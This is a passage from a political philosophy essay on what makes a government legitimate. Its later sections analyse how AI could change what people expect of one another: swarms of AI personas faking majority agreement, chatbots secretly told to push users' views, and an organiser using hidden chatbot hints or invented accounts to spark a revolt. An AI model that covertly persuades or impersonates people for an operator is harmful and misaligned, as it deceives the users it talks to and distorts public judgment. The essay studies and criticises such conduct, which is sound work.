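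The legal philosopher John Finnis based an account of authority on this kind of case in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). A community usually has several reasonable ways to pursue its common good, and it can settle on one only by unanimous agreement or by authority. Large communities cannot get unanimous agreement, so Finnis thinks the responsibility to decide falls on whoever can in fact get people to follow a decision, whether or not anyone has consented.

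Rawls also came to think that most citizens' duties do not depend on anything they have done. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he replaced fair play with a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us". Simmons objects that such a general duty gives the shopkeeper no more reason to pay her own just state's taxes than to send the money to a needier just state abroad.

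The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron answered this objection in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993). He took from Kant the idea that people who live side by side will come into conflict over land and goods, so they need a common body to settle their disputes. Some principles of justice therefore apply only among such people. A foreigner should not undermine the body that administers these principles, but those who live under it must also comply. If several bodies could do the job equally well, Waldron thinks people should support the one that already dominates the territory. On this view, general obedience determines which state a person should support, but she should support it because it does justice among her neighbours.

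Raz offered a more general account, the service conception of authority, which is set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The main claim of this account, the "normal justification thesis", is that in the normal case an authority is legitimate over someone if she would better comply with the reasons she already has by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. She should then let the directive replace her own reasons, not just add it to them.

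For example, suppose the shopkeeper sells meat. She already has a strong reason not to poison her customers, and the food inspectors know more than she does about safe temperatures, so she should follow their rules. If she were an expert microbiologist, the inspectors might have no authority over her on this subject. The council would still have authority over her about water, because her expertise would not help her predict which plan her neighbours will follow. A government's authority may therefore vary by person and subject.

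In *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*, Himma argues that the thesis does not correctly describe when a state is morally legitimate. An accountant might manage a client's savings much better than she does, but he may not order her to sell her house. Raz later added that authority extends only to matters where it is more important to decide correctly than to decide for oneself. This condition leaves the decision about the house to the client. But it is still unclear why having good reason to follow someone's directives should give that person a right to issue them.

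### The colonel's broadcast

Because these theories give weight to being obeyed, they might support a successful usurper's claim to legitimacy. Suppose a colonel overthrows a decent elected government on Monday night and announces on the radio that the whole army has joined him. The claim is false, but everyone who hears it expects the others to give in, and so gives in too. By Wednesday he controls the country. He keeps the courts open and the water rationing in place, and he governs about as well as his predecessors did.

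On Monday night, people had good reason to resist him, since he would have failed if most of them had refused to obey. By Wednesday, only he could coordinate them, so he seems to meet Finnis's condition. If this gives him a right to rule, he got it by lying to people about what the others would do.

Hobbes would accept this conclusion, because he thought that any power able to keep order deserves obedience. Finnis might resist it, because he thinks effectiveness creates only a presumption of authority, which a ruler can lose by governing unjustly or for his own benefit. But the colonel governs well, so this exception does not apply to him.

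A better answer is that people can have a duty to follow a ruler's directives even if he has no right to issue them. Suppose a man steals an ambulance with two patients inside and drives it to the hospital. The patients should keep still and wear their belts when he tells them to, since otherwise they may hurt each other. He still has no right to the ambulance and must give it back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person may owe her obedience to the people it protects rather than to the authority. Similarly, the colonel's subjects may owe it to one another to follow the water plan. They do not owe it to him to inform on his opponents, and they may remove him if they can do so without disaster.

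This answer also weakens the case for the government the colonel overthrew. If that government's only claim was that people obeyed it and so let it do good, then its subjects also owed obedience to one another and not to the government. Coordination can explain why people should follow the council's water plan, but not what claim the elected government had that the colonel lacks.

Buchanan's theory of legitimacy suggests one way to tell them apart. People can coordinate on a standard for rulers as well as on a ruler. If everyone expects everyone else to obey only the winners of elections, the colonel will have trouble getting people to obey him, even if they believe what he says about the army. Maffettone and Ulas call a shared standard of this kind an "enabling constraint", because it limits an institution while helping it to work without relying only on force. But the standard depends on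 what people expect, and the colonel could try to change it. If he succeeded, convergence on a new standard would not be enough to make him legitimate under Buchanan's theory, which requires the practice behind the standard to be morally defensible.

### Acceptance and affirmation

The two governments might also differ in what their subjects think of them. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, gives belief a limited role in legitimacy. GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* summarises his three conditions. Those in power must follow the established rules. People must be able to justify the rules in terms of beliefs they share. And subordinates must express their consent, which Beetham takes to include public acts such as voting or swearing allegiance.

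The colonel breaks the rules at once. A government that has always followed them can still have what Beetham calls a legitimacy deficit if its people no longer share the beliefs behind the rules. For instance, a king might lawfully inherit his throne in a country where nobody still believes in hereditary rule.

Beetham uses "consent" more broadly than this report does, and public acts can mislead, as the sign in the window of Havel's greengrocer did. Beetham could reply that the regime must also be justifiable in terms of what the greengrocer really believes. This safeguard is reasonable, but an observer may be unable to apply it while everyone has reason to hide their beliefs.

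In her dissertation, *Legitimacy and democracy*, the philosopher Amanda Greene argued that a political order is legitimate to the degree that its subjects widely accept it because they think it governs well. She later developed a theory of "quality assent", which Rossi (2020) describes in *Review of Jack Knight & Melissa Schwartzberg, eds, NOMOS LXI*. Under this theory, a regime is legitimate if enough of its subjects see some value in being subject to it, and if their reasons are compatible with its providing basic security for everyone.

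Suppose 60 per cent of a population values the regime, but a third of them value it because it lets them attack a minority without punishment. Greene would not count that third's assent, so the regime has the quality assent of only 40 per cent of the population. She would count the shopkeeper's assent even if the shopkeeper grumbles about her tax, as long as she sees some value in living under the state that collects it.

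It is harder to see what the assent of the 40 per cent could mean for everyone else. According to Simmons, a state may have a right to rule some of its subjects and not others, but it either has that right over a given person or lacks it. One woman's good opinion of the government does not seem to give it any right over a neighbour who thinks it worthless. Greene's theory may describe a valuable condition for a society as a whole without showing what each member owes.

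Song, in *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, tries to show that a person's own attitude can bind her. He starts from a distinction by the political scientist David Easton. People give a government "specific support" when they like its policies or benefit from them, and "diffuse support" when they favour the underlying political system even while they dislike what the government is doing. Song uses "affirmation" for diffuse support that comes from a conviction that the system is morally right.

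Affirmation differs from resignation, in which a person puts up with a government because she sees no way to replace it. The shopkeeper could be resigned to her state and pay every year without thinking it right. Greene's requirement is easier to meet, since even a resigned person may see some value in a state that keeps the peace. Hume's opinion of public interest, that one's government is as good as any other that could easily replace it, would probably meet Greene's requirement but not Song's.

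Affirmation also differs from consent, which can still bind a person after she changes her mind. Someone who affirms her state performs no act of agreement, and Song holds that she is obligated only for as long as she affirms it. He argues that because states claim to rule, affirming a state means affirming its rule and giving it permission to rule. A person who affirmed her state and resisted its authority would contradict herself. Football fans do not give their team any rights over them by supporting it, since a team does not claim to rule anybody.

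This inference seems to fail. Surgery involves cutting people open, just as government involves coercion. A patient may believe that surgery is a good institution, that her hospital runs it properly, and even that the surgeon ought to operate on her tomorrow. The surgeon still has no right to operate until she consents. If she refuses, she may be inconsistent or foolish, but she has not broken an obligation to him.

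Song also argues that most citizens of countries like the United States affirm their states. He cites a study in which measures of diffuse support were typically above 90 per cent. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, 83.8 per cent of people rated the importance of paying taxes at 6 or 7 out of 7 between 1972 and 2006, and 71.3 per cent thought democracy worked well in America. These figures are strong evidence that most Americans were not merely resigned to their system, but weaker evidence that they affirmed its right to coerce them, since someone may think taxes are important because schools need the money. A sizeable minority also doubted that the system worked, and on Song's theory anyone who did not affirm it had no obligation to obey.

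Opinions of this kind can also depend on mutual expectation. Suppose a young man joins the usurper's guard, sees a hundred men salute a ruler they secretly hate, and concludes that they must have some good reason to respect him. After a year he sincerely believes that the usurper is entitled to rule, and he affirms the regime, although his only evidence was the other men's behaviour.

### Acceptance that power has produced

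Song would say that affirmation, like consent, is worthless if it is obtained by deceit or coercion. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005) states a broader "critical theory principle", that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that same power produced their acceptance.

For Williams, the first political question is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. A state must secure these without becoming a new source of terror, and it must offer a justification to each person it claims authority over. The Spartans dominated the Helots, a people they had enslaved, without offering them any justification. They ruled the Helots as open enemies, and in at least one period incoming Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them. But Williams thinks a state that tells people they would be wrong to fight back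 owes them a justification, and that its success in dominating them cannot be one.

People may fail to ask for this justification because a ruler has "drilled" them into accepting his power. Williams regards beliefs that justify the subordination of women or of a supposed race as easy cases. He thinks that these beliefs are false or irrelevant, and that it is obvious why the dominant group would hold them. When members of the subordinate group also hold them, he thinks the most likely explanation is the dominant group's power over them. He admits that in other cases it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power.

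Elsewhere he suggests asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Suppose the peasants of a valley believe that a river god gave their lord's family the right to a third of every harvest. An investigator would first trace the belief's origin, and might discover that the lord's grandfather hired priests to invent the story, burned the older records and flogged anyone who doubted it. She would then look for other support. Perhaps the family also built dams, and the peasants have seen the dams prevent floods.

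Finally, she would tell them what she had found. If they stopped believing the lord had any right to the grain, their earlier acceptance would count for nothing. If they said the god had never mattered much and the dams were worth a third of the harvest, their acceptance would count for more.

Her result would be unreliable if the peasants still feared a flogging, or if years of training had left them unable to doubt. Simmons's brainwashed prisoner, for example, might learn everything that was done to him and still thank his tormentors. She would therefore need other evidence, such as a comparison with a valley the lord does not rule, or interviews with people who left this one as children. This evidence would be imperfect, but together it could show whether the belief survives beyond the lord's reach.

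Greene rejects Williams's principle. According to Rossi, Greene argues that people may be right to accept a regime even if their beliefs about it are false or come from manipulation, and that correct beliefs are not the only thing that matters. Rossi grants that citizens could be brainwashed by a regime into accepting it and still be right to accept it, but asks how likely that is and why anyone should take the risk.

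Both seem to have a point. If a defendant pays a witness, a jury should ignore the testimony, but the defendant may still be innocent. Similarly, the lord may deserve his grain because of the dams, but the peasants' belief in the river god is no evidence that he does. Williams's principle is therefore a good reason to disregard certain kinds of acceptance, but it shows that a regime is illegitimate only if the regime has nothing else to rely on.

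A more serious objection is that every state educates its citizens. It decides what children learn about its history, makes their parents send them to school, and pays for national holidays. If any influence of this kind disqualifies acceptance, hardly anyone's acceptance counts, and no state could meet the standard.

Williams can reply that his principle concerns acceptance produced by coercive power, and that forcing a child to attend school is different from forcing her to believe what it teaches. One teacher might explain the constitution, set readings by its critics and give good marks to a pupil who attacks it. Another might report the same pupil to the police. Pupils of both may grow up to support the state, but only the first teacher's pupils had a fair chance to reject it. Williams says that liberals value free speech in the first instance because people need to know whether their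 state is meeting the demand for justification. Free speech also helps to show whether schooling has left people able to judge.

This reply does not remove the problem, because even in free countries few schoolchildren hear a good argument that their state has no right to rule them. It seems best to treat the principle as a matter of degree, so that acceptance counts for less the more it depends on the state's control over what people can learn and say. Williams himself allows that the considerations supporting legitimacy come in degrees.

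Philosophers also disagree about where the critical theory principle comes from. Williams wanted to derive the standards of legitimacy from politics itself rather than from a prior moral theory, an approach he called political realism. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is a standard for knowledge and belief, and so fits badly with that aim. Hall defends Williams's account of legitimacy more generally against critics who accuse him of relying on hidden moral claims. Someone who does not share Williams's realism can accept the principle without settling this dispute.

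The principle has little bearing on the older guards, who accept no justification for the usurper's power and obey only because of what they expect of one another. But it does apply to the young man who joined them. The usurper may never have lied to him, but he frightened the others into saluting and stopped them from talking, so the recruit naturally concluded that the usurper's power was justified. If the recruit learned why the others salute, he would probably change his mind.

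### A state worth having

Simmons argues that a government may have no right to rule a particular person even if it is just, it benefits nearly everyone, and people coordinate through it and freely think well of it.

He distinguishes justifying a state from showing that it is legitimate. Justifying the state means showing that some achievable kind of state is morally acceptable and better than having no state. This is an answer to anarchists who think that every state is bad. Legitimacy is a right over a particular person, and it must come from something that has actually happened between her and the state, such as her consent.

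Simmons compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and cheap, and may treat all its customers admirably. These are good reasons to be glad it exists, but they do not entitle it to enrol someone who never asked for a policy and send her a bill. Simmons says the same of a state that provides justice and security. People may have good moral reasons to support it, but its virtues alone do not give it a right to command them.

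Kant would reply that joining a state, unlike buying insurance, is not optional. He thought that people's rights are insecure without common laws, so anyone who stays outside the law wrongs her neighbours by leaving them insecure. Simmons answers that this is hard to believe of a single person who refuses to join but respects her neighbours' rights. The others already have the security they want, and she threatens them less than a criminal who is a member does.

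This answer is much harder to accept when many people refuse. Suppose a town of 10,000 needs a flood wall that costs 9 million, and asks everyone for 1,000. If 2,000 people decline, the town raises only 8 million and cannot build the wall. Simmons accepts this consequence. If an institution cannot survive without unwilling members, he thinks this shows that it has no right to coerce them, not that they have a duty to join. Many people will find this harder to believe than the claim that the town may make everyone pay. Christopher Wellman, whom Song quotes, says that denying political legitimacy has implications most people would find very hard to accept.

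Wellman and others avoid that conclusion by using "legitimacy" to mean only a moral permission to coerce, which does not imply a duty to obey. The town could then collect the money by force, and a resident who hid hers would not wrong the town by disobeying it. This view is plausible for the flood wall, but it gives up the stronger right to be obeyed, which governments usually claim. Mutual expectation can help justify a state in this weaker sense, because a state that nobody expected others to obey could not build walls or keep the peace.

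Simmons allows that citizens can acquire special obligations to their own state. He thinks most people under a just state benefit from it or have other significant dealings with it, and that these dealings, if anything, could oblige them to obey it. But some residents have hardly any such dealings, and he mentions people in dangerous inner-city "war zones" and in places the state has largely ignored. On his view, a woman living there owes a tolerably just state no more than a foreigner does, even if she has obeyed it all her life because everyone around her did.

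## How AI can change what people expect of one another

The colonel who seized power with a false radio broadcast caused an engineered shift, a deliberate move from one equilibrium to another by changing what people expect of each other. AI systems may offer new ways to do this because they can pass for people, summarise what others think and talk to millions of users separately. Whether using them this way would be wrong depends partly on what they can do.

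### Opinions and expectations

A message can change what people think of their government without changing what they expect their neighbours to do. In the example of the hundred subjects, a message might privately turn all of them against the regime, but none would revolt if each still thought *p*, the chance that enough others would join, was too low.

People's beliefs about what others think also matter, because they help people predict what others will do. *Why people follow rules* measured beliefs about both what others would do and what others thought, because some people may follow a rule only if enough others follow it, or only if enough others disapprove of breaking it.

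Most experiments on AI and politics measure only the participants' own opinions, so they are indirect evidence about obedience.

### Many voices from one operator

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe how one operator could run thousands of AI personas on social media. Each would have a lasting identity and its own tone, and would adapt to the replies it received. The personas could join unrelated communities, make the same claim in each community's own language, and like the posts that repeated it. People who saw the claim everywhere would think many independent people held that view. Schroeder and colleagues call this an "illusion of majority agreement" and argue that people then adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to the evidence.

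Suppose the shopkeeper reads fifty posts by people who say they live in her town and will not pay this year's tax. The posts are good evidence that many people will refuse if fifty residents wrote them, but no evidence if one operator wrote them all, and she cannot tell which is the case. She may repeat the claim to real neighbours, and if enough of them believe it and stop paying, it will come true.

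Schroeder and colleagues are arguing about what swarms could do, not reporting an experiment, and they describe the harms as "conditional claims". They also cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, which used human staff. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. AI could make such a campaign cheaper and quicker to adapt, but nobody has yet shown that this would make it effective. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa from October, still treats the effects of swarms as a subject for future research.

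In the nearest experiment, a small one, Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss a factual claim and a question of values with three AI chatbots in a group chat. Some participants faced disagreement from all three chatbots throughout. Others faced it from only one, or from one at first and then from the other two as well. On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three disagreed from the start. They moved 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary) further than people who saw the chatbots change sides gradually, which is a medium to large difference. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

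This experiment measured only the participants' own opinions. Three opposing chatbots also make more opposing arguments than one does, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the number of chatbots rather than the number of arguments. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) separated the number of sources from the amount of content in a simulation, and found that many coordinated sources had no reliable advantage over a single source when the audience saw the same amount of content in both cases. But the audience was made up of AI agents, and people may react differently.

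People may follow a crowd even when they know it is artificial. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, about 30 per cent of players followed the majority in a game that rewarded them for being in the minority, and telling them that the other players were bots made no detectable difference. Cruder signals seem to have less influence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) used one account that looked human and another that was openly a bot to give awards to Reddit users. Across 2,442 observations, no type of award increased posting, and awards that the bot said it had given by lottery reduced it. The experiment avoided politics, and an award does not show what a majority thinks.

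### Summaries of what the public thinks

People can't ask everyone in their country what they think, so they rely on polls, newspapers and, increasingly, software. The government of Taiwan, among others, has used an online tool called Polis to consult the public. Participants submit statements of up to 140 characters and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements, but they cannot reply. The software groups people who vote similarly and picks out the statements that won the most agreement in each group, which it labels "consensus comments".

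In *Computing consensus*, a study in linguistic anthropology, Connor (2026) reports that a civic association in a small Dutch city stopped using Polis after a single trial. The association's leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, told her by email that Polis had found consensus among statements with "no substantive connections" to one another.

This is one user's account and does not show how often the problem occurs. The votes were also real. Suppose 80 per cent of a town agree that the library should open on Sundays, and 75 per cent agree that bus fares are too high. Both figures may be accurate, but a resident who reads that the town has reached a consensus may expect her neighbours to support a common programme they have never discussed. Polis does not currently use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, though its developers have experimented with Anthropic's model Claude. Connor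 argues that such models would add to these "illusions of consensus" by writing bland statements that nearly everyone can accept.

The evidence is stronger that AI can distort what people believe about one another when it helps them write. In the main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions. An AI model then wrote its own version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected her view. Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also made the writers seem more alike. Writers edited the AI's version only 23 per cent of the time, and in a follow-up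 study, warning writers about the distortions made no reliable difference.

This experiment did measure beliefs about others, though only about the writer of a single paragraph, not the public. An error of 4.5 points is small, but the errors all tend in the same direction, so they would not cancel out for someone who read a thousand such paragraphs. She might conclude that her fellow citizens are more extreme and more certain than they are, even though nobody intended to mislead her.

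*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates how such a slant might spread through a social network. An AI made some users' messages about abortion slightly more favourable, and the network's average opinion became more favourable as more users adopted the AI. The simulation tracked users' own opinions, not what they expected of others.

### Private persuasion

An AI system can also persuade people one at a time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and earned bonuses for success. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. Its advantage seems to have come from how much it could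 write, because it was no more persuasive than the debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and length.

AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. The effect on signing may matter more for obedience than the effect on opinions, since many subjects of a hated regime already think it is bad. But unlike mutiny, which can be fatal, signing a petition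 in Britain is safe and takes a minute.

Both sets of experiments measured what participants themselves thought or did, not what they expected of others. A single system, or several similar ones, could change millions of people's views in the same way without any of them knowing that the others' views had changed. In 4,088 conversations in *DeliberationBench* (2026), six different models changed people's views in very similar ways. If this happened across a country, a population might turn against its government while each person still thought she was nearly alone.

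Private conversations would change expectations if people knew that everyone was getting the same answers, or if the conversations were about other people. A chatbot that told each shopkeeper on a street that the others had stopped paying would do privately what the colonel did by radio. None of these experiments tested such a message.

### Reasons to expect less

People rarely hold long political conversations with a chatbot unless someone pays them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard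 deviations. Some of the other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points, and the hidden persuasion by about 1, too little to distinguish from no effect.

The hidden persuasion failed partly because 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned. Those who did see it shifted their opinions only a little more. Users also noticed something, since they rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues kept their instructions restrained to avoid suspicion, so an operator who gave stronger instructions might persuade people more but would be easier to catch. This study provides the best evidence about ordinary use, but it too measured only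 people's own opinions.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debating experiments again, a median of ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring about expectations than opinions, because the colonel's lie had to last only from Monday to Wednesday. After that, people could see for themselves that everyone was obeying him.

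Distrust of AI seems to be a weak safeguard against being persuaded by it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 10.7 points even among people with low trust in AI. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that between 63 and 70 per cent of respondents at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of information from these models on subjects including elections. Suspecting that chatbots are working together may protect people better. Some of Lee and Lee's participants thought the chatbots were coordinating against them, and held their own views more firmly.

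Outsiders can check a chatbot by asking it the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers. Swarms of fake accounts are harder to detect. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that researchers have already found networks of fake accounts run by language models, and that older detectors lose accuracy on a simulated network of this kind. Exposure may not undo the damage, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome it, because people who learn that much online talk is fake trust all of it less. A government that feared a revolt could benefit from this distrust, because *p* would stay low if nobody could tell whether a call to protest had real supporters.

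Institutions probably limit all these methods, since people also form their expectations from bills, court cases and conversations in the street. The shopkeeper expects a fine because she knows the tax office has fined other people. If a swarm convinced her that the whole street had stopped paying, a talk with the baker next door might correct her. AI is therefore likely to matter most when people have no time to check what others are doing, or cannot check safely.

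None of the studies discussed here documents a case in which AI changed whether people obeyed a government. Schroeder and colleagues mention deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images) in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but these cases show only that people use AI to influence elections.

### Correcting false beliefs about others

The same tools could show people what others really think. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues built one that summarises what residents say at city council meetings and links each claim to a recording (*Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, 2026). They tested it on 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle, and the share who felt that local government heard their own voice rose from 28 to 46 per cent. The study had no control group, so something other than the tool may have caused part of the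 rise.

The study also does not show that the tool corrected a false belief. Before using it, participants already thought their community's priorities were close to their own, and Yan and colleagues do not report whether this changed. Even an accurate summary of such comments could mislead, because people who speak at council meetings tend to be older than other residents and are more likely to own their homes.

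AI can also add views that a discussion lacks. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found in two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, that a chatbot could do this even when people knew it was an AI. But a chatbot's argument is not evidence that anyone in the group agrees with it.

The usurper's guards would need a count of the real people willing to join a mutiny. A chatbot could ask each of the hundred guards in secret whether he would join if sixty others did, then announce the total to all of them at once. If all hundred said yes, the announcement could end the guards' ignorance of one another's willingness, which keeps the usurper safe. But the guards would have to trust whoever ran the survey, since the usurper could use the same questions to find out whom to arrest.

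## Whether a shift engineered with AI is worse than an inherited convention

A chatbot that could help the guards remove the usurper could also have helped him take power. Many people would object to a government that began this way. But earlier usurpers lied, killed and silenced people without AI, and most of us now treat the governments that descend from theirs as lawful. It is fair to ask why doing the same with AI would be worse.

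### The deflationary argument

A sceptic could answer that it would not be. Hume supplies most of the premises of this deflationary argument, though the conclusion is not his:

1. Almost every government began in force, fraud or both.
2. Governments lasted because people expected one another to obey, not because they had consented.
3. Many of these governments nevertheless have a right to rule today.
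4. A government's origins therefore do not matter to its right to rule.
5. Someone who engineers a shift with AI replaces one convention that nobody chose with another.
6. The shift therefore takes nothing from people that they ever had.

The shopkeeper never consented to her government, so AI would not be replacing government by consent with government by manipulation, as one complaint holds. The sceptic is also right that age alone is no reason to keep a convention. If someone brings down the usurper with an honest count of the guards' intentions, they have engineered a shift, and it is hard to see anything wrong with that.

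The history is largely right too. Hume adds that even the Achaean League, which he thought the freest democracy of antiquity, forced some cities to join. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard murdered an emperor and sold the throne. But what people expect of one another today also comes from what happened after their state was founded. The shopkeeper's neighbours expect her to pay partly because parliament voted for the tax, and partly because earlier generations fought in public over who could vote for parliament. Hume says people's consent counts for least when a new government takes over, whereas in a settled constitution "their inclinations are often consulted".

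Expectations kept most governments in power, but two governments can both rest on mutual expectation without being equally good or equally honest. The two rowers and the usurper's guards all act on expectations, for example, but only the guards would stop if they could talk to one another.

### From rare consent to irrelevant origins

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because consent is rare, a government's origins don't matter. If many governments have a right to rule and hardly any had consent, then a government can have that right without consent. It does not follow that it can get the right by any method. Similarly, doctors are often right to treat unconscious patients who have not consented, but this does not justify lying to a conscious patient to get her into surgery.

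Hume advises people to submit to the government they find "without enquiring too curiously into its origin", because changes of government bring bloodshed and confusion. This is a reason to leave an old settlement alone, whatever its history, and also not to start a new upheaval. Similarly, a land registry may sensibly ignore a fraud from 1650 but should still reject a newly forged deed.

The deflationary argument relies on Hume's tolerance of old usurpations but leaves out his hostility to new ones. In the essay on the original contract, he writes that "violent innovations no individual is entitled to make", and that they are dangerous even when a legislature attempts them. He thinks the violent changes under Henry VIII and Charles I turned out well, but he refuses to treat them as precedents.

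A philosophical anarchist would reject the argument at an earlier step, because he denies that these governments have any right to rule. He could agree that an engineered shift destroys no legitimate authority, but he would still say that the person who engineers it wrongs the people she lies to, just as a swindler wrongs a thief by cheating him.

How much people stand to lose depends on how well they can already consult one another and act together. The shopkeeper can ask the baker whether he means to pay the tax, and she knows the answer comes from him. She and her neighbours can vote against the tax or refuse it together. If someone fills her street's message group with invented neighbours, she loses some of this ability, even though she never consented to anything. The usurper's guards have much less to lose, because he has already cut them off from one another.

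### Four ways to start the same revolt

Consider again the country whose hundred subjects all hate their regime. Each will revolt only if she puts the chance that enough others will join above 5/6, and at present she puts it at 0.5. An organiser uses AI to raise this figure to 0.9 overnight. All hundred revolt, the regime falls, and the organiser forms the next government. She could do this in at least four ways:

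- An open count. Her chatbot tells each subject who runs it and why, asks whether she would join if enough others did, and publishes the total. All hundred say yes.
- A quiet hint. The subjects already use her chatbot for recipes and letters, and it has learned from their conversations that all of them would join. It mentions this to each of them in passing, without revealing that the organiser told it to.
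- An open lie. She announces under her own name that all hundred have promised to join. She has asked nobody.
- Invented subjects. Her system runs sixty accounts that pose as fellow subjects and say they will join.

The table applies four earlier ideas to these cases. None of the philosophers discussed such a revolt, so the answers are inferred from their principles.

| | Simmons: could the subjects consent to her rule? | Puryear: does she bypass their reason? | Williams: would their belief survive the truth about its source? | Gilbert: are they jointly committed before the revolt? |
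|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open count | Yes, if she also asks them to | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Quiet hint | No, because nobody asks | No | Probably | No |
| Open lie | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Invented subjects | No, because nobody asks | No | No | No |

Joining a revolt is not consenting to whoever rules afterwards. On Simmons's conditions, the organiser would have to ask the subjects to accept her government, give them time to answer and punish nobody for refusing. She could do this after an open count, or even after an open lie, because all five of his conditions concern the question and the consequences of objecting. His conditions therefore need to be combined with Beran's exception for deception.

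Puryear's exception for manipulation does not separate the cases. A subject who puts the chance at 0.9 does better by joining, so she has reasoned correctly from what she believes. Nothing has bypassed her reason, even when sixty of the people she is counting on do not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone without her full awareness or understanding, and distinguishes it from rational persuasion, which relies on honest and rational arguments. This distinction works better here because, by that standard, only the open count is clearly persuasion.

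The quiet hint is a milder wrong than the two lies, since what the chatbot mentions is true. But by hiding that she is behind it, the organiser stops people from asking what she has left out, which might be that the army has just bought new rifles.

Williams's principle does not strictly apply to the organiser's campaign, because she has no coercive power until the regime has fallen. The principle would apply to the old regime if that regime had used AI to make people accept its rule, and to her own government if it did so later. But the true messages can be separated from the false ones by his further question, which is whether people would keep a belief once they understood how they came to hold it.

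On Gilbert's theory, invented persons cannot express readiness, so nobody can be jointly committed with them. The open lie creates no joint commitment because the real subjects have expressed nothing to one another. Neither does the quiet hint, even though the subjects really are ready, because each hears about the others in private and does not know that they have heard too. But if a hundred people fill a square on the day of the revolt and see one another there, they may then express readiness. Gilbert thinks that even coercion does not stop a joint commitment from binding, so she might have to say the same of a lie. The subjects would then be jointly committed to seeing the revolt through, but not to obeying the organiser afterwards.

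Real people can also post words that AI has written for them. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this "cyborg propaganda". In their example, a campaign app sends an instruction about a tax bill to five thousand phones. AI writes a different message for each user, in a style that suits her, and she posts it with two taps. LogiVote, a platform that generates comments for people to post on their own accounts, has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The people posting are real, but readers are wrong to think that they are speaking independently.

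On Gilbert's theory, such a user may well express readiness, as does someone who signs a petition that another person drafted. But Kunst and colleagues note that these apps may also pay their users or turn posting into a game. A post made for points need not express anything. Suppose the shopkeeper reads fifty such posts against the tax from people in her town. If they mean what they posted, she is right to expect fifty refusals. She would still be wrong to think that each of them had come to this view alone, and a label disclosing that a campaign supplied the words would correct that mistake.

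### A false belief that comes true

The invented subjects can make the false expectation they create come true. At midnight no real person was going to revolt, but by noon all hundred were in the street, so each of them was right to expect the others. A bank run can happen in the same way, when a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads all its customers to withdraw their money and so causes the bank to fail.

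The organiser's prediction came true, but she supported it by telling each subject that sixty particular people, who never existed, had decided to join. The lie may seem forgivable in this country, because everyone ends up with 3 instead of 0 and the subjects might thank her if they found out.

The result is worse in the country whose subjects like their regime. If the invented subjects make each real subject 95 per cent sure that enough others will join, all hundred revolt. Each has made a sensible choice based on a belief that turned out to be true, yet everyone ends up with 3 instead of 4.

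Even an honest survey could mislead these contented subjects if it used the wrong question. Asked whether they would join a revolt that was certain to succeed, all hundred could truthfully say yes, because joining would be worth 3 and staying out only 2. A fair survey would also have to include a question about whether they wanted the regime to fall. If everyone learned that nobody did, the revolt would probably never begin.

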